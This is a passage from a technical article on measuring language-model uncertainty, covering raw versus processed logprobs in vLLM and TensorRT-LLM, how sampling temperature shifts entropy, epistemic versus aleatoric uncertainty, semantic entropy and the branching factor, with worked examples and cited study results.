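The model and the context are the same in all three rows. A monitor that flags positions above 0.7 nats would flag this one if it used raw logprobs, but not if it used processed ones. Raw values describe the model's prediction, so they are usually better for measuring its uncertainty. Processed values describe the draw that the sampler actually made, which matters for other purposes. In reinforcement learning, for instance, training often needs the probability with which the sampler drew each token.

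With vLLM's default request settings, T is 1 and the truncation rules and penalties are off, so the two modes return the same values. A test at those settings would not show which mode is in use. To compute exact entropy, a user can set the number of logprobs to −1, which returns values for the entire vocabulary.

vLLM treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding, since it can't divide by zero. When every request in a batch is greedy, it computes processed logprobs without dividing by any temperature. In the three-token example without truncation, lowering T from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the processed entropy from 0.59 to 0.01 nats, but lowering it to 0 raises the entropy to 0.90 nats.

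TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's program for the same job, has a similar setting. According to TensorRT-LLM's *SamplingParams*, a reference page on a third-party site, the default is again raw, and the processed mode returns values from after temperature, top-k and top-p are applied. NVIDIA's own *Additional Outputs* page lists uncertainty estimation among the uses of logprobs but doesn't specify whether they come from before or after temperature. It does describe an option, off by default, that returns the logits for every generated token, from which a user can compute the raw distribution.

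Defaults and definitions also change between versions. vLLM's older V0 engine reported logprobs computed after applying penalties and temperature, so a program written for it could give different entropies on the current engine with no change to its code. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* record that TensorRT-LLM 0.20.0 adopted a new definition of logprobs in one of its two workflows, but do not explain what changed.

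A post in the vLLM forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2* describes another such change. The poster's team had patched an earlier version to export logprobs computed after temperature scaling. In version 0.10.2, the processed mode already did this and also applied truncation. Their training results worsened after the upgrade, and they suspected the sampler. But exporting logprobs computed before truncation made no difference, and the cause turned out to be a fault in how their own trainer loaded saved models.

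If the software has applied only a temperature, a user who knows T can recover the raw distribution by raising each processed probability to the power T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the example at T = 0.5, the square roots of 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022 are in the ratio 6:3:1, which matches the raw probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The rescaling requires probabilities for the full vocabulary. With only the top two tokens, the user could recover that one was twice as likely as the other, but not that their probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3. No calculation can restore a token that truncation has removed.

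### How a hotter sampler changes the text

Even raw logprobs depend on sampling temperature when a model generates the text being measured, because temperature affects which tokens precede each prediction. Suppose the first token of an answer is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The raw entropy at the second position is 0.2 nats after A and 2.0 nats after B, which leads to a less familiar kind of sentence. At T = 1, the average raw entropy there is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.38 nats. At T = 2, the sampler picks B a quarter of the time, and the average is 0.65 nats. At T = 0.5, it picks B about once in 82 draws, and the average is 0.22 nats.

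Moving between the three temperatures changes how often B is sampled, but does not change the model's distribution after A or after B. The effect can build up over a long answer because each unlikely token becomes part of the context for every later token.

Stored logits can't correct for this. They can be used to recompute the entropy at any temperature for the contexts in the generated text, but not for the contexts that sampling at a lower temperature would have produced instead. In principle, one could weight each text by how much more or less likely it would have been at the other temperature, but the weights soon become unmanageable. A difference of 1% per token, always in the same direction, multiplies to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. The practical remedy is to generate the text again at the temperature of interest.

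### A temperature sweep on reasoning problems

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, measured this effect in four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). They used questions from five benchmarks: the AIME mathematics competitions of 2024 and 2025, the MATH500 problem set, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and Hi-ToM, which tests reasoning about what people believe. They varied T from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1. For each question, they generated 1,024 traces (answers with their reasoning) at every temperature except zero, where greedy decoding gives a single trace.

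Wu and colleagues computed entropy from the raw distribution and averaged it over all the tokens in a trace, so rescaling could not affect the result. Average entropy still rose with temperature for the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. They attribute this to the less likely tokens that the sampler selects at higher temperatures.

The relation between entropy and correctness also depended on temperature. On questions labeled easy or medium, meaning the model could solve them at different temperatures, the entropy of correct traces rose gradually with T, while that of incorrect traces rose much faster. Correct traces had lower entropy than incorrect ones at high temperatures but higher entropy at low temperatures. A rule that trusts low-entropy answers could therefore work at T = 1 and fail on the same question at a lower temperature.

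Even at high sampling temperatures, low entropy did not reliably indicate a correct trace on hard questions, which the model solved only rarely and only at some temperatures. For an easy problem at T = 1, the entropy distribution was clearly lower for correct traces than for incorrect ones. For a hard problem, correct traces did not always have lower entropy. Only two of the 1,024 traces were correct, which is too few to estimate how entropy and correctness are related on that problem, but enough to show that a correct trace can have high entropy.

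Pooling all the questions hides this. Across all of AIME 2025, correct traces had lower entropy than incorrect ones at the higher temperatures, but most correct traces come from easy questions, so the pooled result mainly reflects the easy questions. Some methods discard high-entropy traces as probably wrong, which on a hard question could remove the few correct answers.

The experiment mainly tested whether sampling at several temperatures solves more questions than sampling at one. The table shows the share of questions with at least one correct trace, averaged over the four models.

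| Benchmark | T = 0.6 only (%) | All temperatures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 47 | 57 |
| AIME 2024 | 52 | 59 |
| MATH500 | 93 | 96 |
| LiveCodeBench | 31 | 37 |
| Hi-ToM | 71 | 81 |

The average gain was 7.3 percentage points, but using all the temperatures also required about twelve times as many traces. To test whether the extra traces explained the gain, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 traces per question at a single temperature, with the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. The extra traces produced some new correct answers, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning behind them and judged them to be lucky guesses. Spreading the traces over several temperatures increased the number of solved questions by two out of 30, or 6.67 percentage points.

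Evidence from individual problems is weaker. In one case, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 traces at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 traces would still fail about 14% of the time. Wu and colleagues also found that the successful traces used a line of reasoning that didn't appear at T = 0.9, but two traces are too few to show that the temperature made the difference.

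Average entropy and its relation to correctness changed considerably with temperature, but average accuracy stayed nearly the same because easy questions dominate it. Someone who checked only accuracy could therefore underestimate how much the choice of temperature matters.

### When cooling raises entropy

In the Qwen3 experiment, unlikely tokens generally led to more uncertain contexts, but this isn't guaranteed. If the likelier token has many plausible continuations and the less likely one leads to a fixed phrase, sampling at a lower temperature will reach the uncertain context more often.

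Mattei and Loureiro construct a small example with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and texts of two tokens. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is 1 with probability 0.51, so the choice is almost even. After a 0, the second token is 1 with probability only 0.01, so it is nearly always 0. (Their prose description of the mechanism swaps the two cases; the values here follow from the probabilities.)

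Lowering the temperature sharpens each distribution, which reduces the total entropy of the text, but it also makes a first token of 1 more common, which raises the total because a nearly even choice follows that token. The table gives entropies in bits, so that the maximum is 1 per token. The raw column shows the model's original second-token entropy, averaged over the first tokens that the sampler picks. The total column uses the rescaled distributions at both positions.

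| Temperature | Chance that the first token is 1 | Raw second-token entropy | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.545 | 1.723 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.549 | 1.549 |
| 1/3 | 0.530 | 0.568 | 1.526 |
| 1/10 | 0.599 | 0.631 | 1.553 |
| 1/20 | 0.690 | 0.715 | 1.509 |

Lowering T from 1 to 1/3 reduces the total entropy, largely because the second token after a 0 becomes practically certain. After that, this token has almost no entropy left to remove. The distributions for the first token and for the token after a 1 are nearly even, so they sharpen slowly. Meanwhile, the first token is 1 more often, which gives the nearly even distribution after a 1 more weight in the total. The total therefore rises to 1.553 bits at T = 1/10, slightly above its value at T = 1. With further cooling, these distributions also sharpen, and the total eventually falls to zero.

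The raw second-token entropy rises each time the sampling temperature is lowered, which is the opposite of the trend in the Qwen3 experiment. Rescaling does not affect this column, so the increase comes entirely from the change in which first token the sampler picks.

This can't happen if temperature applies to whole texts, which means raising the probability of every possible text to the power 1/T and rescaling them all together. The proof for a single position would then apply to the complete list of texts. In the example, the total entropy would fall from 1.549 bits at T = 1 to 0.995 at T = 1/3 and 0.035 at T = 1/10. Whole-text cooling concentrates on the most likely text, 0 followed by 0, which has a probability of 0.49 at T = 1, while token-by-token cooling moves towards 1 followed by 1, which has a probability of 0.26. Real systems rescale token by token because there are far too many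 possible texts to sum over.

The rise in total entropy in this example is tiny and occurs only at temperatures well below those people normally use. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much the effect matters in real language models. But the example shows that a higher temperature doesn't always give more varied text, so whether it does for a particular model and task has to be measured.

### What a measurement should record

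A reported entropy is hard to interpret without the temperature and any truncation rules and penalties used to generate the text, because these affect which contexts the model reached. Researchers should also state whether the logprobs are raw or processed and which program and version produced them. If the interface returned only some of the logprobs, they should state how many.

When comparing two models or two prompts, it can help to use the same finished text in each case and read the raw distribution at every position, so that sampling temperature has no effect on the readings. vLLM and TensorRT-LLM can both return the logprobs of prompt tokens, which makes this possible. However, the model might never have written such a text itself, so the readings may differ from those in ordinary use. To study a model's own answers, it is better to generate them at several temperatures and check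 whether the conclusion holds at each. Recalculating the readings from stored logits would test only the effect of rescaling the distribution, because the generated text would stay the same.

Temperature is an even more direct problem for methods that sample several answers and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. If the three-token distribution with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 represented three possible answers, two samples would agree 65% of the time at T = 0.5, 46% at T = 1 and 37% at T = 2. The best temperature can vary with the model and the task, and finding it requires a search on labelled data. In *Monte Carlo Temperature* (2025), Cecere and colleagues propose drawing a different temperature for each sampled answer. In their tests, this performed about as well as the best fixed temperature without the search, though it still requires choosing a range of temperatures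 to draw from.

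## Many good continuations or missing knowledge: what a spread-out distribution can mean

An entropy of 1.5 nats corresponds to about 4.5 equally likely tokens, but it doesn't show why the probability is spread out. There may be several equally good ways to continue, or several wordings of one fact. The next token may depend on a random outcome, such as the roll of a die. Or the model may not know a fact that has only one right answer. Someone checking the model's work would worry mainly about this missing knowledge, which neither entropy nor top-1 probability can distinguish from the other causes.

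### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers usually sort these causes into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because several outcomes are truly possible. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", the next token is largely fixed, so a model with high entropy there probably lacks a fact. After "Vänern is", a writer could go on in many ways, and even a model with unlimited training data would have high entropy. (The first case isn't perfectly clean, since Vänern is also the largest lake in the European Union.)

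The standard mathematical definition imagines many models that all fit the training data, each with its own next-token distribution p:

entropy of the average p = average entropy of p + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement, called mutual information, is the epistemic part. Suppose we have two models and two possible tokens.

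| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Each certain, but they disagree | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The average distribution is 0.5 and 0.5 in both rows. A single language model gives only one distribution, so the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that per-token entropy alone cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

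Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, approximated a collection of models by running one model many times with random parts of the network switched off. Next-token entropy correlated more strongly with aleatoric uncertainty, and the surprisal of the actual next token correlated more strongly with epistemic uncertainty. The first result follows partly from how aleatoric uncertainty was estimated, as an average of entropies. The second is useful during training, when the actual next token is known, but not when the model is generating new text.

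The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on how one sets up the problem. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier work in which two categories overlap on one measurement but separate once a second is available. The uncertainty that looked irreducible was due to missing information. In language, much depends on what counts as an outcome, since "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different strings but the same answer.

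### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Nobody knows the true distribution of the next token in ordinary text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model's predictions as a substitute. If a small model is uncertain and a large one is confident, the small model probably lacks knowledge that the large one has. If both are uncertain, the text probably allows several continuations.

They mainly paired LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, with its 30- and 65-billion-parameter versions. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the large model could not simply have memorized it. They then took these steps:

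1. They selected tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats).
2. They ran the large model on the same text. Where its entropy was below about 0.2, they labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. Where its entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labeled it aleatoric. They left out everything in between.
3. They balanced the two classes and matched the tokens just before each position, so that a classifier could not succeed merely by learning that, for example, entropy is high after a period.
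4. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the small model's internal activations, to predict the labels. After training, the probe no longer needs the large model.

A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 with the 30-billion-parameter model as the reference and 0.93 with the 65-billion one. The best threshold on the small model's own entropy reached 0.54 in both cases, barely better than guessing. The test deliberately puts entropy at a disadvantage by using only tokens with nearly the same entropy. Over all tokens, the entropies of small and large models are strongly correlated, so a very low entropy in the small model suggests that the large one is confident too. The experiment shows that among positions with similar, fairly high entropy, the network's internal state is much more useful than the entropy value for identifying the cause, which can hardly be inferred from entropy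 alone.

The probe trained on Wikipedia also worked on other text, with an AUROC of 0.82 on code, 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer forums. This makes it less likely that the probe had only learned quirks of encyclopedia articles. Results were weaker for Pythia, another family of base models. The linear probe reached 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code.

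Leaving out the middle cases makes the task easier than it would be in practice. When Ahdritz and colleagues instead split all tokens at a large-model entropy of 1 bit, accuracy with the 65-billion-parameter reference fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The labels also contain errors. Uncertainty about a fact that neither model has learned is labeled aleatoric, and a large model that gives high probability to a wrong token produces an epistemic label just as a correct one does.

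### Testing whether a hint changes the prediction

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither a large model nor training. It takes the small model's most likely next tokens and adds each one to the prompt in turn as a hint. For the lake, one prompt would contain "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", a marker that starts a new document, and then "Vänern is the largest lake in" again. The test records the entropy after each hint and keeps the lowest value. They hypothesized that a model lacking a fact will tend to copy the hint, which lowers its entropy, whereas the entropy will stay high if the model has learned that many continuations are possible.

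Suppose someone knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. They give heads a probability of 0.5, as they would for a fair coin. After one toss lands heads, their probability of heads on the next toss rises to 1 for the trick coin but stays at 0.5 for the fair one. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) applies this idea by training a model to predict pairs of answers to the same question. The model can use the first answer when predicting the second. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the first answer improves its prediction of the second only when it lacks knowledge.

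Ordinary language models are not trained this way, so the hint test does not have the same guarantee for them. Ahdritz and colleagues first checked the idea on a small model trained on artificial questions, some with a fixed answer and others with a new random answer every time. The model copied hints, even wrong ones, for the fixed-answer questions and ignored them for the random-answer questions.

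On real text the effect was much weaker. The hint test's AUROC for LLaMA 7B was 0.71 with the 30-billion-parameter model as the reference and 0.68 with the 65-billion one, compared with 0.56 for entropy alone. For the 30-billion-parameter model, with the 65-billion one as the reference, it was only 0.61. In a separate comparison, removing the document marker cut AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. The test failed with Pythia, where AUROC was 0.53 to 0.54. The hint test provides evidence that some models respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty, but it is poor at telling them apart.

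Later proposals measure other kinds of disagreement. *Uncovering Confident Failures* compares answers from several models of similar size and treats disagreement between models, beyond the disagreement within each one, as epistemic. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) uses disagreement among the many subnetworks, called experts, inside a single model. Neither paper proves that its split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is correct. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) provides a proof under a demanding condition. The predictor must output a mixture of possible distributions that matches the true distributions across all the inputs that receive the same prediction. The aleatoric estimate is then correct on average over those inputs.

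### An uncertain opening word and a confident wrong step

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a logic puzzle in which a Llama model tracks the positions of soccer players through a series of swaps. The model's last sentence begins with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252, compared with 0.222 for "After" and 0.173 for "Now". When Wen and colleagues let the model continue from each of these words, all three sentences placed Claire at left midfielder. The top-1 probability was low, but the choice of word didn't change the answer.

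The answer was wrong because of an earlier mistake. Alice was right midfielder and traded places with Claire, so Claire should have become right midfielder. The model wrote "left", with a probability of 0.773, and gave "right" 0.222. Entropy was about 0.6 nats at that position and at least 1.6 nats at the opening word, assuming the three words reported there were the most likely. A monitor using either entropy or top-1 probability would have flagged the harmless opening word more readily than the mistake.

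Wen and colleagues tested a different signal by adding a little random noise to the vectors that represent the preceding tokens and measuring how much the probability of each generated token changed. In the example, the probability of "At" changed only slightly, from 0.252 to 0.248, while "left" fell to 0.696 and "right" rose to 0.295. In a second version, they chose the noise to make the whole response less likely. This version needs only one extra forward pass and one backward pass (the computation that finds how each input affects the output).

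They then checked how often each signal located the first wrong step in 300 faulty responses. With 10% of a response flagged, the highest-entropy positions included that step 13% to 25% of the time, depending on the model and on whether the problems were mathematical or logical. The second version of the noise test located it 34% to 45% of the time, so it still missed more than half of the errors. Errors are an imperfect sign of uncertainty, since a model can make them confidently.

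### Questions with known odds

For a coin toss, a good answer should come from a spread-out distribution. In their random-choice test, Toney-Wails and Wails drew five responses to each of ten prompts from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, then repeated the test with wording that explicitly asked for a fair or random choice. Every response was a possible outcome, but the probabilities were far from fair. The table gives the average probability of the chosen response under the explicit wording.

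| Prompt | Fair probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both models answered "heads" every time and rolled a 4 every time. GPT-4.1's entropy for the fair coin was 0.008 bits instead of 1 bit. The interface's limit of 20 logprobs cannot explain the gap, because the coin and the die have so few outcomes. Asking for randomness often spread out the probabilities. For example, GPT-4.1's probability for the Shakespeare play it chose fell from 0.66 to 0.2. But the same request raised DeepSeek-Chat's probability for its chosen playing card above its original 0.6.

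In separate conversations, both models described the correct odds, so they had the relevant knowledge, but their next-token distributions did not match those odds. Low entropy here means that the model will almost certainly write "heads", not that it is confident about how a real coin will land. Five responses per prompt are too few for precise estimates, although the coin result is hardly in doubt.

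### Semantic entropy

Different wordings of the same answer are the easiest cause of high entropy to remove. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over meanings instead of tokens. The method has three steps. It samples several answers to the same question, puts answers with the same meaning into one group, and computes the entropy over the groups:

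SE = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the combined probability of all the answers in group c. In one of their examples, a model, when asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. After the two Paris answers are grouped, Paris has probability 0.9 and London 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats.

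Semantic entropy can be zero when token entropy is high. Suppose the model's first token is "Paris" with probability 0.4, "The" with 0.3, "It" with 0.2 and "France" with 0.1, and that each leads to one fixed sentence naming Paris. The first-token entropy is 1.28 nats and the top-1 probability is 0.4, so the model looks quite uncertain. But all four sentences give the same answer and belong to one group, so the semantic entropy is zero. Now suppose the sentence beginning with "It" names Lyon instead. The first-token distribution is the same, but the two groups have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats.

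Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The model was trained to recognize entailment, which holds when one statement follows from another. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The researchers labeled 300 generated answers by hand and found the model's judgments correct 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

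Most of the extra computation comes from generating several answers instead of one. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 are often enough. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 judgments. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group usually takes far fewer. The result also depends on the sampling temperature.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the comparison step is the weak point of such methods. Some variants replace entailment with a general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns each answer into a vector, and then measure how similar the vectors are. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, such an encoder still gave the two versions an average similarity of 0.91, which hides real disagreement. Entailment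 models made the opposite mistake and found disagreement where there was none. They gave pairs of correct answers an average similarity of only 0.29 when one answer was much longer than the other, as with "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital.

These figures seem to conflict with the accuracy above 92% that Kuhn and colleagues measured. This may be partly because Hoche and colleagues chose pairs that would expose each weakness, so their averages don't show how often the errors occur in ordinary samples. Their stronger evidence is that a better way of comparing answers improves the results. They trained an encoder on a model's own answers to place correct answers to a question close together and incorrect ones farther away. Using this encoder in existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 test settings, and the best version had an average AUROC of 0.76,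 against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. The encoder also processes each answer once instead of comparing every pair, but the model still has to generate all the answers.

### Several right answers and unclear questions

Grouping by meaning doesn't help when a question has several right answers with different meanings. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 sets of three related questions to study this. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second has several right answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out information needed to answer it, so the right response is to ask for clarification.

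Researchers tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. For each score, they discarded the most uncertain responses first and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. A result of 0 means the score did no better than discarding at random, and 1 means it put the responses in the best possible order.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions |
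|---|---|---|---|
| Mean next-token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Total logprob | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

Semantic entropy was no better than token entropy on questions with one right answer and only slightly better on questions with several. Performance dropped on the latter because a model can spread its probability among the right answers. If it divides its probability equally among ten valid answers, each has a surprisal of 2.3 nats, and the model appears not to know the answer, even though any of the ten would be correct.

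Unclear questions had the opposite effect, producing lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers did, because the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered it with apparent confidence. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, likewise found that existing methods of estimating uncertainty work well on unambiguous questions but come close to guessing on ambiguous ones.

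*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes detecting ambiguity by generating possible interpretations of a question and measuring how much they differ, without answering any of them. The paper argues against using answers for this purpose. If the same team won two different championships in 2024, every answer to "Who won the championship in 2024?" may agree even though the question is unclear. An unreliable model can also give different answers to two rewordings of a clear question. The best versions of the interpretation-based method detected ambiguity better than answer-based methods and produced far fewer tokens.

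### Comparing candidate tokens in one pass

Some methods try to capture differences in meaning without sampling more answers. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes semantic-entropy probes, which estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal state during a single run. Like the probes of Ahdritz and colleagues, they must first be trained, in this case on questions whose semantic entropy has already been computed by sampling.

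Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, instead compare the most likely next tokens with one another. In one example, a model has written "and $1," and is choosing between "699" and "499". These prices contradict each other, so the method gives the position a high score. A few tokens later, the model is choosing between "an" and "the". That choice doesn't change the facts, so the score is low.

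The method estimates whether candidates contradict each other by counting which tokens appear next to each one in Wikipedia. Two prices appear in similar surroundings and can replace each other, so the method treats them as contradictory. "An" and "the" have less similar neighbors, so it treats them as more compatible. The method then combines these comparisons with the model's probabilities in a matrix and computes a form of entropy from that matrix. If every candidate contradicts every other, the result equals the ordinary entropy of those candidates. Compatible candidates generally lower the result.

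Dentan and colleagues tested the method on 9,359 factual claims in answers from 16 models. It added 5.6% to the time needed to generate an answer. Claim Conditioned Probability, an earlier method that compares candidate tokens using an entailment model, had a slightly higher AUROC, but its comparably accurate versions added 46% to generation time, even on a graphics processor. For the claims each method flagged most strongly (enough to catch up to a fifth of the false ones), average precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, was 78% for the new method and 69% for the earlier one.

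Taking the candidates' meaning into account helps less when measured over all claims. The precision summary was 0.476 for the full method, at its best setting, and 0.452 when Dentan and colleagues used only the candidates' probabilities, which amounts to ordinary token entropy. The method also compares candidates only for the next token. If a model splits its probability between "It" and "The", and the two openings would lead to different cities, the method can't detect the contradiction at that position.

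## How many continuations stay open over a whole text

The effect of choosing a token depends on all the tokens the model writes after it. In Herbold and Lemmerich's tree of possible texts, every complete text is a path from the root to a leaf. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 texts of ten tokens, but a language model assigns nearly all the probability to a tiny fraction of them. The size of that fraction depends on the model, how long the text already is, and which tokens the sampler can pick.

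### From entropy per token to the branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the width of this tree with the branching factor. They start from the entropy of a whole text of N tokens, which is the sum of the next-token entropies along the way. Each is an average over the texts the model might have written up to that point:

H(text) = E[H_1] + E[H_2] + … + E[H_N]

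The exponential of this total is the effective number of texts. A regular tree in which every node has B equally likely branches has B^N leaves after N steps. The branching factor is the value of B at which the regular tree has as many leaves as the model has effective texts:

B = exp(H(text) / N)

In other words, it is the exponential of the average entropy per token. Small differences per token multiply quickly over a text:

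| Branching factor | Entropy per token (nats) | Effective texts of ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.48 | 62 billion |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1 million |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1,024 |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 6 |

The branching factor is an average, so it doesn't show where in a text the branches occur. A model that chooses between two tokens at each of two steps can write four different texts. So can a model that chooses among four tokens at the first step and has only one option at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2, although in the second case the first token determines the whole text.

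There are too many possible continuations to follow them all, so Yang and colleagues sample 50 texts per prompt, average the entropy along each text, average across the texts, and exponentiate the result. For long texts they replace entropy with surprisal, which requires only the probability of each token the model produced.

This works because the entropy at a position is the expected surprisal there, so the difference between the token's surprisal and the entropy averages zero whatever came before. The differences at any two positions are therefore uncorrelated, since the later one still averages zero once the earlier one is known. This means the variance of the sum of the differences over the text is the sum of their variances, which grows no faster than the length of the text, and the variance of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

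The variance of surprisal at a single position is called the varentropy. If it is 1 at every position, the average surprisal of a 100-token text typically differs from its average entropy by about 0.1 nats, which changes the branching factor by about 10%. Averaging over 50 texts reduces the typical difference to 0.014 nats. The differences cancel less in short texts, so Yang and colleagues recommend computing entropy exactly for texts below a cutoff between 20 and 50 tokens.

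The substitution is valid only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution whose entropy is being measured, so it does not work for text the model did not generate.

### Twelve options or one

Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered exam questions, continued stories and news articles, wrote about a topic while avoiding banned words, and continued strings of random tokens. The sampling temperature was 1, with top-p truncation at 0.9.

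At the beginning of a text, the branching factor was as high as about 12 for base models and about 1.2 for their post-trained versions. Over a whole text, post-training reduced it less, by a factor of two to five. In both kinds of model, the branching factor usually fell as the text went on.

Yang and colleagues calculated entropy after truncation, which gives lower values than raw logprobs. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.92 and eight others have 0.01 each. The full distribution has an entropy of 0.45 nats, or 1.6 effective options. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only the first token, so this position counts as one option. A model with a branching factor of 1.2 after truncation probably has many such positions, and its raw distributions are wider than those used to calculate that figure. Truncation lowers the figures for base models too, so it isn't obvious whether it exaggerates the difference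 between the two.

The branching factor also depends on the tokenizer, because longer tokens split the same text into fewer steps, each covering more text. This can distort comparisons between Llama and another model family, but not between a base model and its own post-trained version, which share a tokenizer.

Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. More information did not always lower the branching factor. In the task with banned words, a longer list could raise it.

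### Sampling settings and repeated answers

If few tokens are plausible at each step, changing the sampler should make little difference. On science and mathematics questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, Llama-3-70B scored 78.0% at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, and 63.5% at a temperature of 1 without truncation. The same change lowered its post-trained version's score only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Yang and colleagues conclude that post-trained models typically lose less than 10% of their score, but in their results Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about a fifth, falling from 63.0% to 50.5%.

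They also measured how much accuracy varied when they repeatedly sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, taking either one answer per question or the majority vote of 16. The DeepSeek models in the table are Llama models further trained on long written reasoning.

| Model | Branching factor | Standard deviation, one answer | Standard deviation, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1.31 | 27.8 | 9.2 |
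| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.23 | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 36.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 31.5 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 27.1 | 9.1 |

Among models of the same size, those with a lower branching factor gave more consistent results, but this did not hold across sizes. The two DeepSeek models have the same branching factor, but the smaller one's results varied almost twice as much with a single answer. The base and post-trained 70-billion-parameter models differ in branching factor by only 0.03, far less than on the other tasks, yet they differ greatly in consistency. Ability probably also affects consistency, because a model that gets a question right half the time varies more than one that nearly always gets it right.

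### Why the text narrows as it grows

The branching factor also declined after strings of random tokens, so the decline may not come only from a story or an argument constraining what can follow. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the effect of removing a model's own output from its context. They replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model wrote more. It stayed lower and fell again faster in the post-trained models.

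A meaningful surprise had a similar effect. In one scenario, a robot carries a fragile package and plans to use corridor B. The branching factor of the next step was higher after a message that a cart was blocking the corridor than after a message that the robot had arrived there as planned. The effect was smallest in the most heavily post-trained models.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) extends this to fluent text. Asked to think of a food, a post-trained model may settle on one before writing the first token, whereas a base model would be expected to leave many foods open. In the experiment, a post-trained model continued an answer whose opening was on a different topic from the one it would have chosen. Its entropy over tokens 6 to 300 was higher than usual in every subject area tested, even when the model had written the opening itself on another occasion, so fluent text can also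 reopen the choice, not just gibberish.

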